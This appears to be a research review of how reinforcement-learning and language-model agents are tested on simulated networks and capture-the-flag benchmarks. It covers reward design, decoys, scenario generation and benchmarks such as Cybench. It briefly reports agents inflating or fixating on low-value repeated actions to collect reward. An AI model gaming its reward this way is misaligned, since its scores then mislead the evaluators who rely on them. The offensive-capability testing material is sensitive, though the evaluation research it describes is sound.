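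A single short run is very weak evidence of an agent's ability. In the sample output in Microsoft's guide, the random agent earned 194 points and the deep Q-learning agent 139 in one ten-step episode on the chain of machines. The random agent scored higher because it was lucky and the learning agent had no time to learn. Microsoft includes the output only to show that the software is working.

### What a wrong move costs

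Kunz and colleagues found that a rule about invalid actions could determine whether an agent learned to attack at all. They trained agents on the toy network for 300,000 steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. The training was 6,000 times as long as a person's first game of 50 actions. They then switched off learning, typically ran each trained agent for 25 more episodes, and reported its average reward.

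For this experiment, they used A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The network had no defender. Whenever the agent chose an invalid action, their software replaced it with a random valid one. They compared three rules for the reward that the agent received in such cases:

- With a penalty of 1 point, the trained agent scored 0.
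- With the ordinary reward for the replacement action, it scored 283.
- With a reward of 0, whatever the replacement achieved, it scored 359.

The penalty taught the agent to avoid risk. Most possible connection attempts are invalid, so the agent stopped trying to connect and chose only actions that were sure to be valid, even when they gained it nothing. As a result, it never moved through the network. This was a reasonable response to the scoring, because an agent that kept guessing could lose up to 2,000 points in an episode, more than five times what the most successful agent earned.

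Under the second rule, the agent got credit for moves the software had chosen at random, and Kunz and colleagues think this distorted what it learned about which actions were worth taking. A reward of 0 removed both problems, because a failed guess then brought neither a penalty nor undeserved credit.

The network and the algorithm were the same in all three cases, so a score of 0 does not show that A2C cannot learn this attack. The rule for invalid actions has a large effect by the standards of this network. Kunz and colleagues cite CyberBattleSim's documentation, in which a trained Q-learning agent earns about 270 over 1,500 steps and a deep Q-learning agent earns up to 430. That 160-point gap is less than half the gap between the best and worst rules for invalid actions. Kunz and colleagues give no margins of error for the three scores, which matters more for the difference between 283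 and 359 than for the score of 0.

The size of a penalty can matter as much as its presence. Bates and colleagues tested this in CybORG with a defender that had won a public contest on that network. They trained it from scratch 15 times with each set of penalties, then scored every version by the original penalties to make the results comparable. The defender faced two attackers. One knew the network's layout and headed almost directly for the operational server, while the other knew nothing about it and searched each part of the network before moving on. The table shows average scores over 100 steps, with scores closer to zero being better.

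| Penalties during training | Against the direct attacker | Against the searching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 1 and 10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by ten | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by ten | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the two larger ones multiplied by ten | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Dividing every penalty by ten made the defender learn more slowly and end up much worse against the searching attacker, even though the change does not affect which strategy has the better total. Raising only the larger penalties had almost the same bad effect, though this is a different kind of change because it makes the important server count for more relative to the least important machines. Both problems appeared only against the searching attacker, so a test with the direct attacker alone would have missed them.

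Bugs in the environment can also shift the scores. The contest-winning defender originally scored −13.8 against the direct attacker. After the organisers fixed two bugs in CybORG, Bates and colleagues retrained the defender, and it scored −16.0, the baseline used in the table.

### When somebody fights back

In most of these tests, no defender opposes the attacker. Kunz and colleagues included a learning defender, which lost as many points as the attacker had earned in its last move. They also deducted 5,000 points if the defender failed to keep 60 per cent of the network available.

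The first defender tested acted at random. It soon shut down too much of the network, and the average episode ended after 140 steps. In that time, a random attacker earned 61 points and a trained one 73. The same trained attacker earned 320 in an undefended network, where it had the full 2,000 steps. The random defender lost the game, though the attacker's scores alone could make it look excellent. Under the goal in Microsoft's example, the attacker would have won.

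The trained defenders were a greater obstacle. Kunz and colleagues tested them against attackers trained with A2C and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a related algorithm that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. Both attackers had learned in an undefended network. One type of defender had trained against a random attacker, and the other alongside an attacker that was also learning. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

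| Attacker | No defender | Defender trained against a random attacker | Jointly trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 320.6 ± 34.1 | 127.1 ± 52.1 | 98.5 ± 22.6 |
| PPO | 320.2 ± 31.5 | not listed | 137.8 ± 51.7 |

With a defender present, the attackers kept between 31 and 43 per cent of the reward they earned without one. The two attackers scored almost identically without a defender, so those scores show how well they exploit an undefended network but give little indication of how they cope with resistance. Kunz and colleagues conclude that joint training produced the better defender. The results for the A2C attacker suggest this, but the two intervals overlap, so the evidence that the defenders differ is weaker than the evidence that either is better than no defender.

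The defenders could also see at every step which nodes the attacker had infected, an advantage no real security team has. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker might do much better against a defender with less information, or in a larger network with fewer bottlenecks. They also report from later work that a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that attacker but poorly against one trained with A2C, so a defender's score depends partly on its opponent.

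Joint training gave the clearest example of a misleading score. In a first version, the attacker averaged 6 points over 2,000 steps and the defender averaged −6, close to the maximum of 0. The defender scored this well because the attacker was weak. Even in a network without a defender, the same attacker earned only 6 points, far fewer than the random attacker had collected in 140 steps. During training, the defender had kept breaking its availability limit, which ended the episode and sent the attacker back to the start before it could learn the later stages.

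When Kunz and colleagues let training episodes continue after such a breach, the attacker scored 96 points against the defender and 310 without one. In a later comparison in the same paper, a jointly trained PPO attacker scored 118 in an undefended network, and the paper does not explain the difference from 310. Kunz and colleagues say joint training is much less obviously beneficial for attackers than for defenders.

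### Winning by chance among decoys

Walter and colleagues measured wins as well as rewards. They considered two attacker goals: owning a set share of the real nodes and taking the most valuable asset. In their version of the toy network, the two goals were equivalent because the most valuable asset was at the end of the route. They trained attackers without a defender for 250 episodes of up to 5,000 steps each and varied the number and position of the traps.

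Four of Microsoft's agents played the attacker. One used tabular Q-learning and another deep Q-learning. A "credential lookup" agent tried every unused credential it held before doing anything else, and a random agent picked any valid action. Their win rates, with the traps placed from the start of the route onwards, were as follows:

| Attacker | With decoys | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 65.0% | 27.4% |
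| Deep Q-learning | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Random | 59.1% | 18.9% |
| Credential lookup | 0% | 0% |

The random agent won as often as the deep Q-learning agent with both kinds of trap. Walter and colleagues attribute its surprisingly good performance to the small number of valid actions at each step. The limit of 5,000 steps must help too, since it is about 250 times the length of the best route through the original network. Because an agent can win by chance under these conditions, a win does not show that it has learned anything.

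Cumulative reward separated the agents better in at least one case, the network without decoys, where the deep Q-learning agent collected more reward than any other. Goel and colleagues compared six types of agent by cumulative reward and also found deep Q-learning clearly better than random search. Their networks included long chains with traps, and they limited episodes in the capture-the-flag network to 1,500 steps. A random agent is therefore an essential control in this kind of test. If it meets the goal as often as the trained agent, the designer needs a harder goal, a lower step limit or a different measure.

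The credential lookup agent's failure reflects the traps more than its general skill. It works only by trying credentials, and the real nodes contain useless credentials for the decoys. Honeypots did more damage to the other attackers, because their false credentials and links add many valid but useless moves.

Walter and colleagues also measured the share of actions that each attacker wasted on traps, which wins and rewards did not show. The tabular agent wasted mostly connection attempts. With honeypots in the network, the deep Q-learning agent wasted more remote attacks and fewer connections. A defender could use such differences to decide which trap to place where. With only one decoy, a copy of either the Azure storage node or the Azure resource manager hindered both the tabular and the credential lookup agents.

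The 100-point penalty for touching a trap represents an alarm. In a real network, the defenders could remove the attacker after the first alarm. Here the attack continues, and the attacker can make up for ten alarms by taking one node. Over many episodes, it can also learn which nodes to avoid by setting off alarms that a real intruder could not risk. An agent can therefore earn a high total reward in this scenario with an attack that the defenders would have noticed almost at once.

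### Behaviour behind the reward curve

Goel and colleagues, who studied what agents were doing as their rewards rose and fell, warn that an agent may inflate its reward without advancing the attack by repeating actions of little value, such as connecting to a code-sharing service or checking whether a machine responds. They give this as a reason for their study but do not measure how often it happens. Their own simple formula would prevent it, because repeating an action does not increase a sum of node values. The risk comes from the extra rewards that designers add to help agents learn. If an action earns even a small reward each time, an agent with thousands of steps can collect it thousands of times. C-CyberBattleSim guards against this by penalising agents for taking a node they already own or revealing one that is already visible.

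They did observe an agent that got stuck on such an action. They trained a PPO attacker for 50 episodes on a chain of 500 nodes and recorded the entropy of its choices, which is high when the agent spreads them over many actions and zero when it always picks the same one. For the first 18 episodes, entropy was high and the reward improved. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell almost to zero while the reward was still rising. The reward then collapsed and did not recover. From episode 28 until the end of training, the agent's preferred action was connecting to the code-sharing service.

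This failure showed up in the reward only late in training. An evaluator who had stopped training when the reward peaked would have reported a good score for an agent that had already stopped exploring. The experiment does not confirm the warning about inflated rewards, because the reward fell during the useless repetition.

In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train an attacker on a capture-the-flag network, where its reward normally levelled off at about 470. They added two kinds of defence. The first restored each compromised node with a probability of 0.3, which cut the reward to between 60 and 70 per cent of its usual level. The second, at two points during training, removed the action the attacker relied on most. Each time, the reward dipped briefly and then recovered almost fully as the agent found another method, although the average error in its estimates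 (the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule) rose about sevenfold at the first removal.

A defender could learn from this result that fixing the one weakness an attacker uses most may hardly reduce what the attacker achieves if other routes lead to the same nodes. The result also means that two agents with the same reward may have attacked in quite different ways.

Rewards from separate studies are harder still to compare. Attackers facing no defender score about 320 in Kunz and colleagues' tests and about 470 in Goel and colleagues', while Walter and colleagues' scheme allows up to around 14,000. All three used a version of Microsoft's capture-the-flag network. The differences reflect the rewards, step limits and settings the researchers chose, so a score means little without the maximum possible score and a random agent's score under the same rules.

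Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, avoid this problem by judging agents with a measure that plays no part in training. They counted the nodes that the attacker held, both during each step and at its end, and took the larger number:

Score(t) = max(nodes compromised during step t, nodes compromised at the end of step t)

The distinction matters because the attacker and the defender both act in the same step. If the attacker takes a third node and the defender immediately restores it, an ordinary simulator reports two compromised nodes at the end of the step, while the new score records three.

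With this measure, they compared defenders trained on different rewards. Dense rewards gave the defender a number at nearly every step, for example −1 for each compromised node plus penalties for its own actions. Sparse rewards gave a number only in special situations. In a simple simulator with networks of 2 to 50 nodes, the defenders that did best on average had learned from a sparse reward of +1 when no node was compromised and −1 when all of them were. They also sparingly used the defensive actions that the dense reward penalizes, although their own reward had no such penalty.

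A sparse reward worked only if the agent received it often enough. Defenders that received −1 when the whole network was compromised, and nothing otherwise, performed worst. The +1 for having no compromised nodes gave defenders regular feedback because that state is common in a small network. An attacker rewarded only for reaching a distant server lacks this regular feedback, but these experiments did not train attackers.

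The score has its own weakness, because it counts every node equally. In the five-node example, it would record four compromised nodes for agent A and three for agent B, which would make A look more harmful even though B took the machine worth more than all the others combined.

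## Varying a scenario so that a memorised route fails

An agent can score well in a fixed network from memory alone. Microsoft's toy CTF network is the same in every episode. If no attack fails by chance, a program that plays back a recorded list of winning actions succeeds every time without reading any observations.

Evaluators therefore change the scenario between training and testing. What a success then shows depends on what they changed:

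- **Surface detail** covers the names and order of machines, the text of the flag and the wording of program code. The route and the weaknesses stay the same. An agent that still succeeds does not depend on familiar labels.
- **Layout** covers the number of machines and the connections between them. The old route no longer leads to the goal, so an agent that succeeds can find its way using what it observes.
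- **The kind of weakness** is the technique the attacker needs. In training, a stolen password might open a server, while in the test only a flaw in the server's software does. An agent that succeeds has skills beyond the techniques it practised.

### One chain at two sizes

To test changes of layout, CyberBattleSim includes a chain of alternating Linux and Windows machines whose length the designer can set. Each machine holds the password for the next, and the last one holds the flag. The attacker repeatedly runs a local attack to reveal a password, then uses it to connect to the next machine.

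Microsoft trained an agent on a network of size 4 and ran it on one of size 10 with the same structure, then did the reverse. It judged that the agent performed very well in both tests, and published reward curves without a table of figures.

A list of actions recorded on the chain of size 4 would run out partway along the longer chain. But an agent needs only one general rule to pass, which is to search each new machine for a password and then connect to the next. Passing the test shows that the agent has learned this rule, but not that it could handle a network with branches and dead ends, because neither chain has any.

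### Observations without node numbers

An agent can learn such a rule only if its observations mean the same thing in every network. Suppose the database server was always node 3 during training, and the agent learned that attacking node 3 brings a large reward. In another network, node 3 may be a printer. Microsoft suggests using the properties of machines, such as the software they run, or features that reflect how the attack has developed, instead of node numbers.

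Changing the number of hosts is also a problem because it changes the size of the agent's observation and the number of actions it can take. The second CAGE challenge was a public contest in 2022 for programs that defend CybORG's simulated factory network. Its standard observation uses four bits for each of 13 hosts, for a total of 52, and the defender has 2 + 13 × 11 = 145 possible actions. If one host leaves the network, the observation shrinks to 48 bits and the number of actions falls to 134. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it cannot run at all after such a change (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024, *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*).

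One solution is to apply the same small function to each machine's description separately. *NASimEmu* (2023), a framework that adds virtual machines to the simulator NASim, includes an agent built this way. The agent accepts any number of machines in any order and has far fewer parameters than the fixed-size neural network it was compared with.

C-CyberBattleSim also makes the agent's set of actions independent of any particular list of vulnerabilities. A language model converts each vulnerability's description into a series of numbers, and similar descriptions should produce similar numbers. An evaluator can therefore test the agent on a vulnerability that was absent from its training.

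### A scenario generator, step by step

C-CyberBattleSim is short for Continuous CyberBattleSim, which Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment presented in 2025. It generates networks in these steps:

1. It collects services. The program queries Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, for the services in use and the number of devices that run each version.
2. It looks up weaknesses. For each version, it retrieves the known vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database. A classifier then predicts which of the attackers' aims in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue each one serves. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Data Scraping*, the default collection has 172 service versions and 829 vulnerabilities.
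3. It draws the settings of a new network at random from ranges that the designer has chosen.
4. It chooses a type for each node, such as a Windows computer or an industrial controller, and gives it compatible services. Each service brings its real vulnerabilities with it.
5. It adds obstacles, such as firewall rules, and gives nodes data and values.

C-CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation* gives these ranges as an example:

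| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 10 to 100 |
| Number of services | 1 to 3 |
| Probability of a firewall rule, in each direction | 0 to 0.33 |
| Probability that a node knows a neighbour | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Probability that a node holds data | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Probability that a node's details are partly hidden | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Probability that the attacker needs higher privileges | 0.2 to 0.8 |
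| Probability that a service is shut down | 0 to 0.2 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0.6 to 1 |

Several of these settings make the attack longer. If a node's details are hidden, the agent has to use a discovery action to see them. If a node requires higher privileges, the agent needs more than one successful attack on it. If a node has no record of a neighbour, the agent can't find that neighbour by searching from the node.

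Random failure alone can stop a recorded list of attacks from working. If a route needs ten attacks that each succeed with a probability of 0.8, all ten work first time in only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of episodes. However, an agent that repeats each attack on the list until it works would still win in an unchanged network, so the layout still needs to change.

The sampled services resemble real networks only loosely. The chance of choosing a service depends on the weight

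w = 1 + log(number of devices that run it).

Because of the logarithm, a service on a million devices gets less than twice the weight of one on a thousand, so rare services are much more common in the generated networks than on the internet. This adds variety but makes the networks less realistic. The default collection also starts from the 50 most vulnerable services in the Shodan results, which makes the simulated company easier to attack than an average one.

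C-CyberBattleSim ranks the finished networks by complexity, using factors such as the number of nodes and the probability of firewall rules. It uses the simplest networks for training, harder ones for tuning and the most complex for the final test. An agent that does well on the final test has coped with networks that are both new and harder than those it trained on. If its score drops, the evaluator cannot tell whether novelty or difficulty caused the drop. A second test set of new networks, as easy as the training ones, would separate the two effects.

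### Solvable networks of comparable difficulty

A random generator can also produce a network with no route to the goal, and an agent's failure on such a network is not evidence of its ability either way. An evaluator can check for this with a simple search that starts with the nodes the attacker owns, adds every node and credential the attacker could obtain from there, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the search finds the target, a route exists, although it may be too long for the step limit. The order of moves doesn't matter as long as no defender takes back what the attacker has gained.

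Another method repairs each network as it is built. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of NASim that runs up to 80 times as fast as the original. Its generator distributes hosts among subnets (separate sections of the network) and places weaknesses at random. It then ensures that each subnet has at least one host with an exploitable service, so that the attacker can enter any subnet it can reach. Every sensitive host must also have a service the attacker can exploit to get in and a process it can exploit to gain higher privileges. If a network doesn't meet these requirements, the generator adds only what is needed to meet them.

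It also connects subnets at random, using a setting called topology density as the probability that one subnet can reach another. Some subnets stay inaccessible to the attacker, so two networks with 26 hosts can differ greatly in how many of those hosts can be attacked.

Solvable networks can still offer very different rewards. An agent earns 50 points for each sensitive host, so a network with two of them offers about 100 points and one with six offers about 300. Simon and colleagues correct for this during training by dividing each reward by roughly the most the agent could earn:

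r̂ = r / (number of sensitive hosts × value of one)

A complete success then scores about 1 in either network. This makes the scores comparable but doesn't make the networks equally hard. To isolate the effect of layout, Simon and colleagues kept the density of weaknesses and the total number of hosts fixed and varied only the topology density. They trained agents at three densities and tested each agent at five, on 50 networks per density.

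The density used in training mattered little with 16 hosts but mattered a lot with 26 and 40. Agents trained on the sparsest networks did best at every test density, including densities higher than any they had trained on. Simon and colleagues' explanation is that sparse networks often have only a few reachable machines, so the agent can learn short attacks before it attempts long ones.

Random variation alone was not enough in dense networks. With 26 hosts and the highest training density, agents that had a memory and trained on a new random network in every episode solved about 19 per cent of the test networks. Agents solved over 90 per cent when their training method returned them to the networks from which they could still learn the most. With 40 hosts, agents scored low even when tested at the density they had trained on. After a billion steps at a medium density, an agent trained with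 PPO solved about 15 per cent of networks and one trained with a form of Q-learning solved about 37 per cent.

These results cover only changes in network layout, since all the networks had the same two operating systems, three services and three processes. Simon and colleagues' software also removed from the agent's options any exploit that didn't match the target. The successful agents could find routes through unfamiliar networks, but they didn't have to work out which exploit fitted a machine.

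### Defenders from the CAGE challenge

Changes to surface detail can reduce an agent's performance more than changes to layout. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six defenders in the second CAGE challenge, and one came second. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), they tested all six on three altered versions of the network without further training.

Two of the versions swap the names and operating systems of some machines but keep the network's original shape. One swap involves four user machines and changes the order in which the attacker discovers other machines, and the other involves two company servers. The third version leaves every machine as it was but gives the attacker additional paths from the user machines to the servers. The table shows three of the defenders. Each score is the sum of a defender's average results against two attackers in games of three lengths, and a perfect score is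 0.

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models that vote | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| One model, trained in stages | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One model, trained on a random mix of attackers | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

The swaps worsened the six defenders' scores by 30 to 213 per cent. With the extra paths, the scores ranged from 2 per cent better to 43 per cent worse. The voting defender was the best of the three in the original network and the worst after either swap, so a ranking from a fixed network can reverse after a small change.

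Wolk and colleagues trace the problem to the observation, in which each digit describes one particular host. The defenders had learned how to respond to "the host in position 7" but had no general rule for a server with a given operating system. Some of their decoys probably also stopped working, because a decoy service runs only on certain systems. Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps the least realistic of their changes, since a company usually knows some facts about each machine but is less likely to know every path an attacker could take.

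A simple rule that restored machines after an alert scored within a few percentage points of its original result in all three versions. But its original result was −824, and a consistent score is of little use unless the defender also performs well.

Wolk and colleagues also changed the attacker that searches each part of the network before moving on, allowing it to attack machines it had already taken. This made it waste moves, and three simple defenders, including one that did nothing, scored 11 to 24 per cent better against it. But five of the six trained defenders scored 11 to 65 per cent worse. The new attacker sometimes retook machines it had lost, which the old one never did, so the trained defenders faced situations they had not seen in training.

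Nyberg and Johnson tried to make a defender that does not depend on the machines' positions. It treats the network as a graph and combines each machine's description with those of its neighbours. They trained it on a version of the CAGE network that they count as having 13 hosts and tested it on seven versions with 10 to 16. The best design received no penalty in 31 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 39 per cent for seven ordinary defenders that had each trained on their own version. Untrained defenders received a penalty in every episode.

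The results behind the average range from 0 per cent with 12 hosts to 89 per cent with 10. Nyberg and Johnson also removed the decoys, so their defenders' results are not comparable with those from the contest. The observation doesn't include a machine's operating system, and ordinary defenders can infer it only from the machine's position. A defender that ignores positions therefore cannot tell which decoys will work. It would need a better observation as well as a better neural network to do so.

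### New versions of challenges on real software

An organiser can generate many versions of a challenge on real software, even though it has no list of nodes to reshuffle. picoCTF did this in 2014, when 3,185 eligible school teams took part. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, gives the example of a cipher that works like rot13 but with a variable shift. For each version, a program created a new flag, added it to a standard message and picked one of 26 shifts.

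The new flags exposed copying, because a team that submitted the flag from a version it had not received had probably got it from someone else. About 0.8 per cent of submissions to such problems contained another version's flag, and 14 per cent of teams submitted one at least once. In a test of agents, the same check could reveal that an agent had recalled a flag from a published solution. But every version is solved by the same method, so new flags do not stop anyone from reusing a method they already know.

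Two faults in the contest show why a generator needs more than a check that each version is solvable. One challenge used a different cipher with 256 possible keys, and the organisers generated 100 versions. In one of them, the random key was 0, which left the message unencrypted. That version received more than twice as many right answers as wrong, while in the others wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about ten to one. The other fault was that a flag-checking program cut off a final "t" or "d", so it rejected correct answers in about one version in 13. The organisers had solved several versions by hand in advance without encountering the error. Comparing success rates across versions can reveal both types of fault.

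More recent work rewrites a challenge's code but leaves its weakness in place. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues started with 16 Python challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from another collection, InterCode. They turned each challenge into a family of 24 equivalent tasks, including the original. Their program, Evolve-CTF, runs the original solution on every new version to confirm that the solution still works.

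They tested 13 configurations of nine language models released in the second half of 2025 or shortly before. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 1,040 attempts per type of change:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Loops that never run added | 88.5% |
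| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Code encrypted and compressed by an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

The success rate on the original challenges is high because Honarvar and colleagues chose ones that strong models could already solve. Renaming hardly affected the models, but swapped names and systems were among the most damaging changes for the CAGE defenders. A language model can read code to see what it does, whereas those defenders had only a position in a list to work from.

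Adding all four types of clutter lowered the agents' success rates much more than adding any one type, even though Honarvar and colleagues limited the total amount so that the code stayed about the same length. The agents used tools roughly twice as often, mostly to search for the relevant lines. About 98 per cent of all failures in the experiment came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and 1 per cent came from submitting three wrong flags. The lower success rates therefore reflect how much extra work the agents could do within the token limit, and a higher limit might raise them.

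Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied program, and nearly all models solved them in every version. If models always solved these three, their success rate on the other 13 was only about 12 per cent after obfuscation. This low rate suggests that few models had memorised the flags, since a memorised flag would work in any version.

All of these rewrites change only surface detail, however drastic they look. Varying the kind of weakness requires swapping the vulnerabilities themselves. In *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)*, Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues (2017) describe a program they built to do this for university teaching and student contests. The program creates virtual machines that run real software with randomly selected flaws.

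The designer writes constraints, and SecGen chooses the rest at random. For example, a scenario may require one flaw that lets a remote attacker in as an ordinary user and another that then gives full control of the machine. SecGen picks suitable flaws from its collection, along with services, accounts and passwords. It can also nest its choices, for example generating a flag, encoding it with a randomly chosen method and placing it where a randomly chosen vulnerability will reveal it. The attack has the same two stages each time, but the player has to find out which techniques they require.

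To test an agent on unfamiliar vulnerabilities, an evaluator would have to exclude those vulnerabilities from its training. C-CyberBattleSim assigns networks to training and testing by complexity, so the same vulnerability can appear in both. SecGen labels its modules by vulnerability and difficulty, so an evaluator could reserve some vulnerabilities for testing and match their difficulty to that of the ones used in training. This is harder with a language model, because its training text may already describe any published vulnerability.

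Generators also have trouble producing the hardest challenges. Burket and colleagues observe that a good problem for experts usually depends on something unique, such as a rare flaw or a surprising combination of flaws, and that much of the difficulty lies in discovering it. A second version of the same problem would not surprise someone who had solved the first.

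## Challenges on running software for language-model agents

Agents trained in CyberBattleSim never issue a real command. Evaluators therefore need to know whether skills learned in simulation transfer to real software, and what it takes to use real software from the start.

### From the simulation to virtual machines

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the detail a simulation loses. A human attack team may have more than ten ways to discover machines on a network, each relying on a different technique, but the simulators reviewed in the paper offer a single action called "network discovery".

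They conclude that agents trained on such abstractions cannot move to a real network. This is too strong for a simulation whose designers matched its actions to real tools. CybORG is one of the simulators on their list, and about two-thirds of the transfers from CybORG to virtual machines worked in the test that Kunz and colleagues describe. Still, about a third failed in a network of three machines, so success in simulation is a poor predictor of success on a real network.

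Li and colleagues built their own simulation from recordings of a network. Their environment, CyGIL, has an emulated half made of virtual machines, which the agent attacks through CALDERA, a tool that professional attack teams use in exercises. CyGIL records each action a together with the agent's observation before it, o, and after it, o′. A program then estimates the probability of each result by counting:

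P(o′ | o, a) = (times a led from o to o′) / (times the agent took a at o)

If a command worked 8 of the 10 times the agent tried it in the same situation, it works with a probability of 0.8 in the simulation. When the agent tries something that is not in the recordings, the program uses the most likely result, which for an attacker is usually that nothing changes.

In the test, the attacker already controlled one office computer and had 80 steps to reach the domain controller, with 16 actions to choose from. Training on the virtual machines took between 7 and 20 days, depending on the algorithm, mainly because running real commands and resetting the network after each episode take time. In the simulation, three algorithms learned the best attack in 6 to 26 minutes on average.

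Those minutes don't include the time spent making the recordings. Ten days of random actions did not produce enough useful data. Recordings of a complete training session did, but collecting them took about as long as training an agent on the virtual machines. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between the virtual machines and the simulation. They trained an attacker on the virtual machines for 35.5 hours, until it began to improve, and built a first simulation from the data. The attacker trained in that simulation for 29 minutes, then returned to the virtual machines for about an hour and collected better data. A final agent learned the best attack from that data in 4 minutes. The whole procedure took about 37 hours, and the final agent carried out the best attack in all 50 test runs on the virtual machines.

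The agent attacked the same network that the recordings came from, so the result shows that the simulation copied that network faithfully, but not that the agent could attack a different one. A different network would need new recordings.

The first stage took 35.5 hours for more than 8,000 steps, or about 16 seconds per step including resets. A language-model agent needs no training in the test environment, so it takes far fewer steps. At 16 seconds per step, the 15 steps allowed in Cybench would take four minutes. Real software is therefore fast enough for testing language models even where it is too slow for training other agents.

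### How a challenge is packaged

A contest leaves behind some files, the code of a server that ran for a weekend and a web page for submitting flags. An evaluator has to turn these into a package that a program can start, run and score without human help. In Cybench and similar sets, the package has six parts:

- **Task description.** It states the goal and the target, for example to capture the flag on a named server.
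- **Starter files.** The agent can open and run the local files. It can reach remote files only through the network, by sending requests to a task server. If the agent receives a copy of the server's code, that copy contains a dummy flag.
- **Containers.** A container is an isolated package of software that runs beside others on one computer. The agent works in a container with Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools, and each task server has one or more containers of its own.
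- **Tools.** The agent needs at least a command line.
- **Budget.** Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds per task, with limits of 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. They raised the output limit for one model, o1-preview, because it often returned nothing under the lower one.
- **Flag checker.** Cybench's checker marks the submitted answer and also searches the output of the agent's commands, so an agent that has found a unique flag does not fail for forgetting to submit it.

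Designers differ most in the tools they provide. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) gave models a command line and separate functions for creating a file, decompiling a program into readable code, checking a flag and giving up. They withheld the decompiling function from categories such as web security, where a model might waste time trying to decompile code that was already readable.

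Old challenges also stop working. Shao and colleagues began with 568 challenges and had validated 200 when they published. Many of the older ones depended on outdated versions of other software, so the team stored each server as a prebuilt container. In addition to their solution scripts, Zhang and colleagues added an automatic probe that checks whether each task server responds. Without such checks, a broken server would look like a failure by the agent.

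### Cybench as a full case

The 40 tasks in Cybench come from four contests held between 2022 and 2024: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCERT CTF. They cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. Nearly half appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the tested models.

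One task, MOTP, is a login page protected by one-time passwords. The player has to find a username and password that the programmer left in the files, then use a flaw in how the page checks its input. Zhang and colleagues broke the task into five subtasks, each a question with a short answer. The agent has to identify the file that contains the credentials, the file that contains the flaw, the faulty part of the code, the kind of input that gets past the check, and the flag. For each subtask, it has five rounds and may answer once.

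Subtasks allow three measures of performance. GPT-4o's results on MOTP show how far apart they can be:

| Measure | What counts | GPT-4o on MOTP |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | The flag, without seeing the questions | 0 |
| Subtask-guided | The flag, after working through the questions | 1 |
| Subtask | The share of questions answered correctly | 4/5 |

GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly but named the wrong file for the flaw. Success with subtask guidance is weaker evidence than unguided success because the questions reveal information. For example, asking which file contains the flaw reveals that the password check has one, and no model found this flaw unaided.

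The measures also rank models differently. These are the results of four of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

A different model leads each column. One task counts for 2.5 percentage points in the first two columns, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o without guidance was only two tasks, and some of the ranking may be due to chance.

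The first solve times gave a much clearer result. Without guidance, agents succeeded at least once on 73 per cent of the tasks that the fastest human team solved within 11 minutes, and on none that took longer. With guidance, the only success on a task that took people longer than 11 minutes was GPT-4o's on MOTP, which took them 52 minutes. These times depend on which teams entered each contest, and Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing MOTP's time directly with times from the other contests.

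### Two earlier sets

InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench each draw on a single contest.

| Set | Source | Tasks | Level | Evidence of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF | 100 | High school | Its authors needed 3.5 minutes per task on average |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW, a contest run from New York University | 200 | University | Organisers gave each task 1 to 500 points in advance |
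| Cybench | Four contests | 40 | Professional | First solve time |

Points are the organisers' guess at how hard a problem will be. To relate points to solve times, Zhang and colleagues compared one of the highest-rated challenges in NYU CTF Bench with a Cybench task that took the fastest team 45 minutes. The hardest Cybench tasks took many hours, so Cybench includes harder problems than NYU CTF Bench, but its scores are less precise because it has a fifth as many tasks.

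Shao and colleagues tested five models in 2024, gave each five attempts at every challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Their percentages for each category imply that GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each. Two open models, Mixtral and Llama 3, solved none. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 gave up in about half of their failures.

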